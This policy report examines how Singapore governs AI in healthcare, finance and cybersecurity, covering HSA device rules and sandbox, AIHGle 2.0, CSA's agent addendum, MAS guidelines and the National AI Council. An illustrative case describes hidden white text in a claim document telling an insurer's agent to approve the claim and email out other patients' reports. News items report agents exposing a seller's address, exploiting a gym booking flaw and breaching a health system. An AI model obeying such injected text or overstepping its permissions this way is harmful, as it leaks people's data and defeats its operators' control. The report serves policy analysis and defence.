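Under AIHGle 2.0, the clinic should still enter the software in its registry, test it before use and keep monitoring the results. Ideally, the tests should cover the languages, accents and drug names that its doctors hear every day. The doctor has to check each note, because a summary that leaves out an allergy could lead to a dangerous prescription later, even though the software never recommended a treatment.

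Now suppose the vendor adds a feature that reads the transcript and suggests that the patient has pneumonia. The use becomes Clinical and the software becomes a medical device, which the vendor must register with HSA. The clinic may see this as a routine update to a product it has used for months. A registry that lists only product names would not show the change, so it would be sensible to record each system's functions too.

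Some software that supports clinical decisions may not count as a medical device. The Health Sciences Authority's *Update for Guidelines on Risk Classification of SaMD* (2025) added a criterion for excluding such software, which is that its recommendations come solely from established clinical guidelines. A program that looks up the standard vaccination schedule for a child's age would seem to meet this criterion. A language model that infers pneumonia from a conversation probably would not, since its answer also depends on patterns in its training data.

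Unlike AIHGle 2.0, these Health Sciences Authority (HSA) guidelines help companies work out whether a binding law applies to them, so a vendor that misreads them could end up supplying an unregistered device. An earlier edition, *Guidelines on Risk Classification*, stated that it reflected existing policy and created no new controls.

### Where the guidelines rely on other agencies

MOH and HSA developed AIHGle 2.0 with help from IMDA and the PDPC. AIHGle 2.0 refers readers to IMDA for general AI governance, to the PDPC for personal data and to the Cyber Security Agency (CSA) for secure design, rather than rewriting their advice for hospitals. This reduces the risk of conflicting advice and lets each agency update its own material.

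The drawback is that a hospital has to combine several sets of guidelines itself. The clinic with the transcription tool would need AIHGle 2.0 for oversight, the PDPC's guidelines for the recordings and CSA's for security. It would also have to check HSA's guidelines whenever the vendor added a feature.

Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues compared four documents on AI with five professional codes. They call Singapore's health AI documents a "patchwork" whose parts may be comprehensive on their own but "struggle to integrate with one another". They found that AIHGle recommended involving all stakeholders without specifying who should represent patients, or whether patients' views could change a design. They say the documents they reviewed included no guidance specific to generative AI, which suggests they assessed the 2021 edition of AIHGle. They also left out IMDA's frameworks, so their study cannot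 show whether the division of labour in AIHGle 2.0 works.

### HSA's sandbox for public healthcare

Hospitals also build their own AI, and the device rules can then apply to them as manufacturers. Since 13 February 2026, the Health Sciences Authority (HSA) has exempted some of this software from registration and manufacturer's licensing. Its *Health Products (AI Standalone Mobile Application — Exemption) Order 2026* covers Singapore's three public hospital groups and their licensed institutions, Synapxe, and the MOH Office for Healthcare Transformation. HSA calls this a sandbox, a space for trying out products under lighter rules.

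The exemption is available only for Class A and Class B software, the two lowest risk classes, and has several conditions:

1. A senior doctor, at consultant level or above, supervises the software's development.
2. The developers are all public healthcare entities. A hospital cannot use the exemption for a product it makes jointly with a private company.
3. The developer notifies HSA that it is making the software, and the supplier notifies HSA again before anyone deploys it.
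4. The chairman of the medical board or the chief executive of the institution that will use it endorses it first.

The Health Sciences Authority's *Response to Feedback from Public Consultation on the Proposed Exemption* (2026) describes further safeguards. Developers must confirm each year that their quality management meets ISO 13485, an international standard for medical devices, and deployers must tell patients when they use sandbox software in their care. The Order does not list either requirement as a condition of the exemption, so the legal basis for both is less clear. The duty to report adverse effects still applies, and a breach can lead to a fine of up to S$20,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both.

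Some respondents to the consultation wanted stricter controls, including eventual registration of every product. Others wanted HSA to admit private hospitals and software companies. HSA decided to start with public healthcare, where organisations already have to follow common cyber and data security rules, and to consider a wider scope later. It will discuss registration with developers when they want to deploy a product more widely across public healthcare.

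For now, the rules for a tool can depend as much on who built it as on what it does. An app developed by a public hospital to assess mild eczema might qualify for the sandbox, while a private company would have to register an identical app. A transcription tool that suggested diagnoses for any illness would be less likely to qualify, even in a public hospital, because HSA limits the sandbox to non-critical conditions and doctors could also use the tool with patients who have critical ones, such as heart attacks.

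### Generative AI, agents and consumer apps

Rules that depend on a product's purpose work best when the product has only one. Singapore General Hospital's *AI in healthcare* points out that a single generative AI model can summarise medical information and also suggest diagnoses, whereas regulators designed their approach for tools that produce specific decisions. A doctor could ask a general-purpose chatbot to shorten a referral letter and then ask what is wrong with the patient. The second request is a clinical use, but HSA's rule depends on what the chatbot's maker intended, and the maker may never have intended it for diagnosis. In such a case, most of the safeguards have to come from the hospital's policies and the doctor's judgement.

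The number of AI agents is also a problem. According to *Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How* (Tan, 2026), public healthcare staff had created over 12,000 agents by August 2026 on AgentSea, a platform that Synapxe built. Tan, a senior minister of state in both MDDI and MOH, described one that gathers a patient's history, care plans and outstanding follow-ups before a consultation. This looks like Clinical-Ops, but anything the agent leaves out could still affect the diagnosis. Many of the 12,000 are probably experiments, but a hospital would still struggle to test and monitor thousands of small tools as carefully as it does an X-ray system.

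Tan said the authorities must move from "assuring outputs to assuring actions". He asked what an agent should never be allowed to do and whether staff could stop it quickly. He pointed to the duties in AIHGle 2.0 as a foundation. Those duties do not yet answer his questions in detail.

A consumer app may involve no hospital or doctor. HSA's rules still apply if the app has a medical purpose, so a company that sells an app for diagnosing skin cancer has to register it. But a chatbot that offers general advice on sleep, diet and stress may be neither a medical device nor part of a licensed healthcare service. AIHGle 2.0 discusses consumer apps, but MOH has no healthcare licence to use as leverage over the chatbot's company, and HSA has no product registration to withdraw. The PDPA protects the user's personal data and general consumer law still applies, but the guidance on the quality of the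 advice, including IMDA's, is mainly voluntary. The chatbot could therefore tell someone with chest pain to rest and drink water before any health regulator has examined it.

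## Where does cybersecurity fit, and how do the agencies coordinate?

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), like IMDA, writes AI guidance for every industry, but it deals only with the risk that someone will attack an AI system or use it to get into other systems. A hospital's X-ray tool could be accurate and fair and still be easy to hack. CSA is part of the Prime Minister's Office, but MDDI, IMDA's parent ministry, manages it.

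### CSA's guidelines and the addendum on agents

CSA published its Guidelines on Securing AI Systems in October 2024 after a consultation that drew 28 submissions. The guidelines set out principles, and a Companion Guide lists practical measures that CSA plans to update as the technology changes.

The threats include adversarial machine learning, in which an attacker deliberately manipulates a model, for example by adding false examples to its training data. In a supply chain attack, the danger comes from something the organisation obtained elsewhere, such as a downloaded model. AI can also worsen ordinary security risks, such as data breaches. CSA's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) divides the work into five stages:

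1. **Planning and design.** The organisation teaches staff about the threats and assesses the risks.
2. **Development.** It checks what it gets from suppliers and protects its models and data.
3. **Deployment.** It secures the infrastructure, prepares for incidents, and has testers attack the system as an adversary would.
4. **Operation and maintenance.** It watches for unusual behaviour and sets up a process for disclosing vulnerabilities.
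5. **End of life.** It disposes of the data and the model securely, since an old model can reveal parts of its training data.

CSA covers all five because protecting only the model is not enough. An attacker who cannot fool a bank's fraud detector might still steal the password to the server it runs on.

CSA finalised an addendum on AI agents on 17 June 2026. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the two main risks it covers are rogue actions, in which an agent does something harmful or unintended, and the disclosure of sensitive data to an attacker who has manipulated the agent. CSA recommends that the system's owner assess how autonomous the agent is, map its workflow to find where an attacker could get in, and add controls that match the agent's capabilities. An owner who rents an agent as an online service may be unable to change its design, but can use the map to ask the vendor specific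 questions. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) includes worked examples on coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection.

The addendum does not cover fairness, transparency or AI safety in general. It also leaves out criminals' use of AI for cyberattacks and scams, so a bank could follow all of it and still be unprepared for a hacker using a powerful AI model.

Both the guidelines and the addendum are voluntary. The Cybersecurity Act 2018 is binding, but its strictest duties apply to critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services such as banking, electricity and healthcare. Owners of these systems must report certain incidents, assess risks at least once a year and arrange an audit at least every two years. These duties cover an AI agent that is part of such a system, but might not cover an identical agent in the same company's marketing department.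 CSA can investigate cybersecurity incidents at other organisations, but it cannot penalise a company simply for ignoring the AI guidelines.

### Three sets of guidance on agents

| Document | Addressee | Risk addressed | Main recommendation | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's agentic AI framework | Any organisation that deploys agents, whether it built or bought them | Harmful or unauthorised actions; unclear accountability | Limit the agent's powers and have a human approve high-stakes steps | Voluntary |
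| CSA's addendum | Owners of agent systems in any industry | Attacks on or through an agent | Map the workflow, find the weak points and add controls | Voluntary |
| MAS's AI risk guidelines | All financial institutions | Risks from all AI, including agents | Oversee AI from board level, with controls in proportion to risk | Supervisory expectation, in stages from October 2027 |

IMDA's and CSA's guidance overlaps a lot on what an AI agent should be allowed to do. Both recommend restricting an agent's permissions, IMDA mainly because the agent may make mistakes and CSA mainly because someone may hijack it. A firm that stops its agent from making large payments reduces both risks.

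IMDA added a testing kit for agents on 14 October 2026. Developers using it identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. They examine what the agent did throughout a task as well as its final output. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported that an agent handling an online sale gave a buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. That agent could have passed a test that checked only whether it had arranged a sale.

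### An illustrative case: an insurer's claims agent

Suppose MAS's guidelines have fully taken effect, and a health insurer buys an AI agent that reads medical reports, compares them with the customer's policy and settles claims of up to S$5,000 without human review.

| Question | What applies | Who could act if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the agent, and how risky is it? | MAS's AI guidelines | MAS |
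| Does it treat groups of customers fairly? | FEAT principles and MAS's AI guidelines | MAS |
| Which payments need human approval? | MAS's AI guidelines and IMDA's agentic framework | MAS |
| May the insurer use and keep the medical reports? | PDPA and the PDPC's guidelines | PDPC |
| Could an attacker manipulate it? | CSA's addendum, MAS's technology risk rules and the PDPA's security duty | MAS and the PDPC; CSA if the system is critical infrastructure |

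Suppose a dishonest customer submits a medical report containing a line of white text that a person would not notice. The text instructs the agent to approve the claim and email the customer the last ten reports it has read. If the agent obeys, both of the main risks in CSA's addendum occur at once. Mapping the workflow should have identified uploaded documents as a possible route for an attack, and the insurer could then have prevented the agent from emailing any medical files.

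MAS could examine the insurer's controls and act on any breach of its binding rules. The PDPC could investigate the leak of the other patients' reports and impose a fine. The police could investigate the customer for fraud. CSA wrote the most relevant advice, but it would probably have the smallest role in enforcement unless the system was critical infrastructure.

Fewer agencies would have a role if the agent misread reports about a rare illness and underpaid those patients, because there would be no attacker and no leak. MAS would be the main regulator, and the patients could appeal to the insurer, take the dispute to the industry's resolution centre or sue under their policies. The PDPC might also be involved, because the PDPA requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to keep personal data accurate when they are likely to use it in a decision about someone.

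The health authorities have little role, even though the agent routinely handles medical information. AIHGle 2.0 covers AI used in patient care, which does not include paying for past treatment. The boundary is less clear if the insurer also uses the agent to approve operations in advance, because a refusal could delay surgery. Even then, the insurer would not be the healthcare provider.

### How the agencies coordinate

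Cross-references are the easiest form of coordination to find. MAS and the health authorities both refer to IMDA's work. In a May 2026 parliamentary reply about AI-enabled cyber risk, MDDI pointed companies to CSA's addendum. These references show that officials know about each other's documents, but are weaker evidence that anyone has compared the details.

**Joint drafting** is better evidence of coordination, because the agencies have to agree on a text. In 2026 MOH produced its Cybersecurity and Data Security Essentials for healthcare with CSA, IMDA and the PDPC, so a clinic has one document from all four bodies. CSA also says government partners helped develop the addendum on agents, but its announcement does not name them.

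Some ministers have posts in two of the domains. Josephine Teo heads MDDI and is the minister in charge of cybersecurity, according to CSA. Tan Kiat How is a senior minister of state in both MDDI and MOH. Gan Kim Yong is deputy prime minister and chairman of MAS. Teo could settle a disagreement between CSA and IMDA herself, but one between IMDA and MAS would involve at least two ministers.

The agencies are linked more formally on critical infrastructure. The Cybersecurity Act allows the minister to appoint officials from sector regulators as assistant commissioners of cybersecurity, so someone who knows banking can help oversee the security of banks. CSA and the sector regulators also act in parallel. In May 2026, CSA urged the boards of all critical infrastructure owners in writing to check whether their defences were adequate against the newest AI, while MAS met bank chiefs about the same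 threat, as Singapore Law Watch's *MAS bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats* described.

**Taskforces** include industry, but each has stayed mostly within its own sector. On 28 July, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS) announced the AI-Driven Cyber and Technology Risk Taskforce, which had been meeting since May (MAS and ABS, 2026). Its members come from MAS, ABS, the three large local banks (DBS, OCBC and UOB), the stock exchange and two payment infrastructure companies. They will share experience, test AI-enabled defences and develop guidance for financial institutions.

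The announcement lists neither CSA nor IMDA as a member. In October IMDA set up its own taskforce on AI-enabled cyber threats for telecoms and media, with more than 20 leaders and experts. Its report is due in the first half of 2027. Separate groups make sense because a bank's payment network and a mobile phone network have different weak points. But both sectors face attackers with the same AI models, and a flaw in shared software could affect both.

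Similar parallel work is under way on how to identify an AI agent and the person responsible for it. AsiaOne reported three projects in November 2026:

- MAS is developing SAFR with financial and AI firms, partly to verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through.
- IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, could also identify agents.
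- GovTech, the government's technology agency, is building an internal registry of public agencies' agents and the officers responsible for them.

Tin Pei Ling, a member of Parliament, proposed a national registry where anyone dealing with an agent could check its identity and mandate. Jasmin Lau, replying for MDDI, supported the aim of avoiding "walled gardens" but said the government would build on emerging standards before deciding whether a registry was needed. Waiting is reasonable while the technology is new, but if the projects settle on incompatible methods, a company's agent could need one identity to pay a bank and another to deal with a ministry.

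### The National AI Council and the Missions

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced the National AI Council in his Budget speech on 12 February 2026 and chairs it himself. Singapore Budget's *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage* (2026) describes it as an inter-ministerial committee. According to Mothership's *S'pore to establish National AI Council, to be chaired by PM Wong* (2026), the other members at launch were:

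- Gan Kim Yong, deputy prime minister
- Ong Ye Kung, minister for health
- Josephine Teo, minister for digital development and information
- Tan See Leng, minister for manpower
- Chee Hong Tat, minister for national development
- Jeffrey Siow, acting minister for transport

The Council directs the national AI strategy and commissions National AI Missions, programmes that each use AI to transform a whole sector. The first four are in advanced manufacturing, financial services, connectivity (air, sea and land transport) and healthcare. These sectors produced about 40% of Singapore's economic output in 2025, according to the Singapore government's (2026) May update to the strategy. In November, MAS (2026) and the Future of Finance Institute announced initiatives to support the finance Mission.

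The Council's third function comes closest to regulation. The Singapore government (2026) said in a Budget annex that the Council will "unlock regulations and resources" to speed up the development and use of AI. This gives the Council influence over rules, mainly to remove obstacles. Its stated functions do not include licensing companies, writing guidelines or punishing breaches. Gan, Ong and Teo are members and could use the Council to settle disagreements between finance, health and digital policy, but this is not a stated function either.

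### Overlaps, gaps and dual roles

Firms in regulated sectors may have to do some work more than once. The insurer above would assess its agent's risks under IMDA's framework, model the threats for CSA's addendum and rate the agent's materiality for MAS. All three exercises start from the same facts, such as what the agent can access and how freely it acts. A well-organised insurer could collect these facts once and reuse them, but a small firm might pay a consultant to work out how the documents fit together.

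A recent IMDA scheme could reduce the burden by letting one good test report serve as evidence for several agencies, if they are all willing to accept it. Under the scheme, the AI Verify Foundation accredited its first five companies to test AI applications in October 2026. Each accreditation is valid for a year and covers particular skills.

The government responds to the overlap by pointing out that sectors differ. In the strategy update, it said healthcare, finance, transport and critical infrastructure each require "domain expertise and ownership". This is a strong argument for separate rules on diagnosing cancer and approving loans, but a weaker one for basic tasks such as listing an agent's permissions, which are much the same in every sector.

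Other firms have the opposite problem, because no sector regulator has given them specific guidance on AI. AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026) reported that an employee at Bee Cheng Hiang, a food retailer, sent emails using an AI-generated script that exposed more than 95,000 customers' email addresses. The PDPA covers this kind of harm, but an AI system can also cause harm without leaking data. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent that exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove another person from a waiting list. Gyms have no sector regulator like MAS to ask who approved the agent or how it was tested.

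In *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, the journalist Tan (2026) reports that Tan Kiat How answered such concerns by saying that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents, and that private companies should "take appropriate care and responsibility". Sector regulators already work with critical infrastructure operators on safeguards, "whether voluntary or not", Tan Kiat How added, but the gym and the food retailer do not have that kind of help.

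Several agencies both promote and oversee AI. IMDA develops the digital economy, MAS develops and supervises the financial centre, and MOH licenses public hospitals and wants them to use more AI. According to TechNode Global (2026), Wong said in his Budget speech that the government would better align research, regulation and investment promotion so that agencies "act in concert". An agency with both roles can learn early which rules are impractical, but it may also hesitate to restrict a product it helped launch.

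There is little direct evidence that promotion has weakened oversight. A critic could cite the extra year that MAS gave firms for life cycle controls, but MAS also refused to narrow the guidelines' scope. Outsiders could judge this more easily if agencies published their reasons whenever they softened a proposal.

The agencies have not published a rule for resolving conflicts between their guidelines either. For example, one of the security controls for AI agents is continuous logging, which helps investigators reconstruct an attack. But the PDPA requires organisations to stop keeping personal data once they no longer need it, and logs full of medical details would attract attackers. The insurer could remove names from its logs and delete the logs on a schedule, but it would have to decide for itself how long to keep them.

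The law settles some conflicts. A statute overrides voluntary guidance, and other written law prevails over the PDPA's data protection rules where the two are inconsistent. Guidelines are not written law, so these rules do not settle differences between two agencies' advice. Firms will put their own supervisor first, so CSA's advice, like IMDA's advice to banks, could have less influence than CSA's expertise deserves.

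### Stronger safeguards under study

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government health system. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities weeks later. At least three Singapore MPs then asked how their government was managing the risks of AI agents.

On 6 October Teo replied that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, as CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported. No Singapore government agency had received a report of a cyberattack by an unsupervised agent. The next day Alex Yam, an MP, asked whether AI developers had to report incidents to the authorities promptly. Tan Kiat How said Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies that take responsibility, and that the government would keep reviewing its incident reporting rules. He also argued that Singapore could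 not depend on warnings from others, since criminals can adapt public models and will not report themselves. He is right, but requiring developers to report incidents would still have helped in a case like Australia's, where the developer knew weeks before the victim did.

A general law is also possible. In its May strategy update, the government said it was "assessing the need for horizontal AI legislation" and that its approach should stay practical. Any binding safeguard for high-risk AI would need a definition of high risk, and the agencies currently classify AI differently. For example, the insurer's claims agent could count as high-risk for MAS and CSA but fall outside the health categories.
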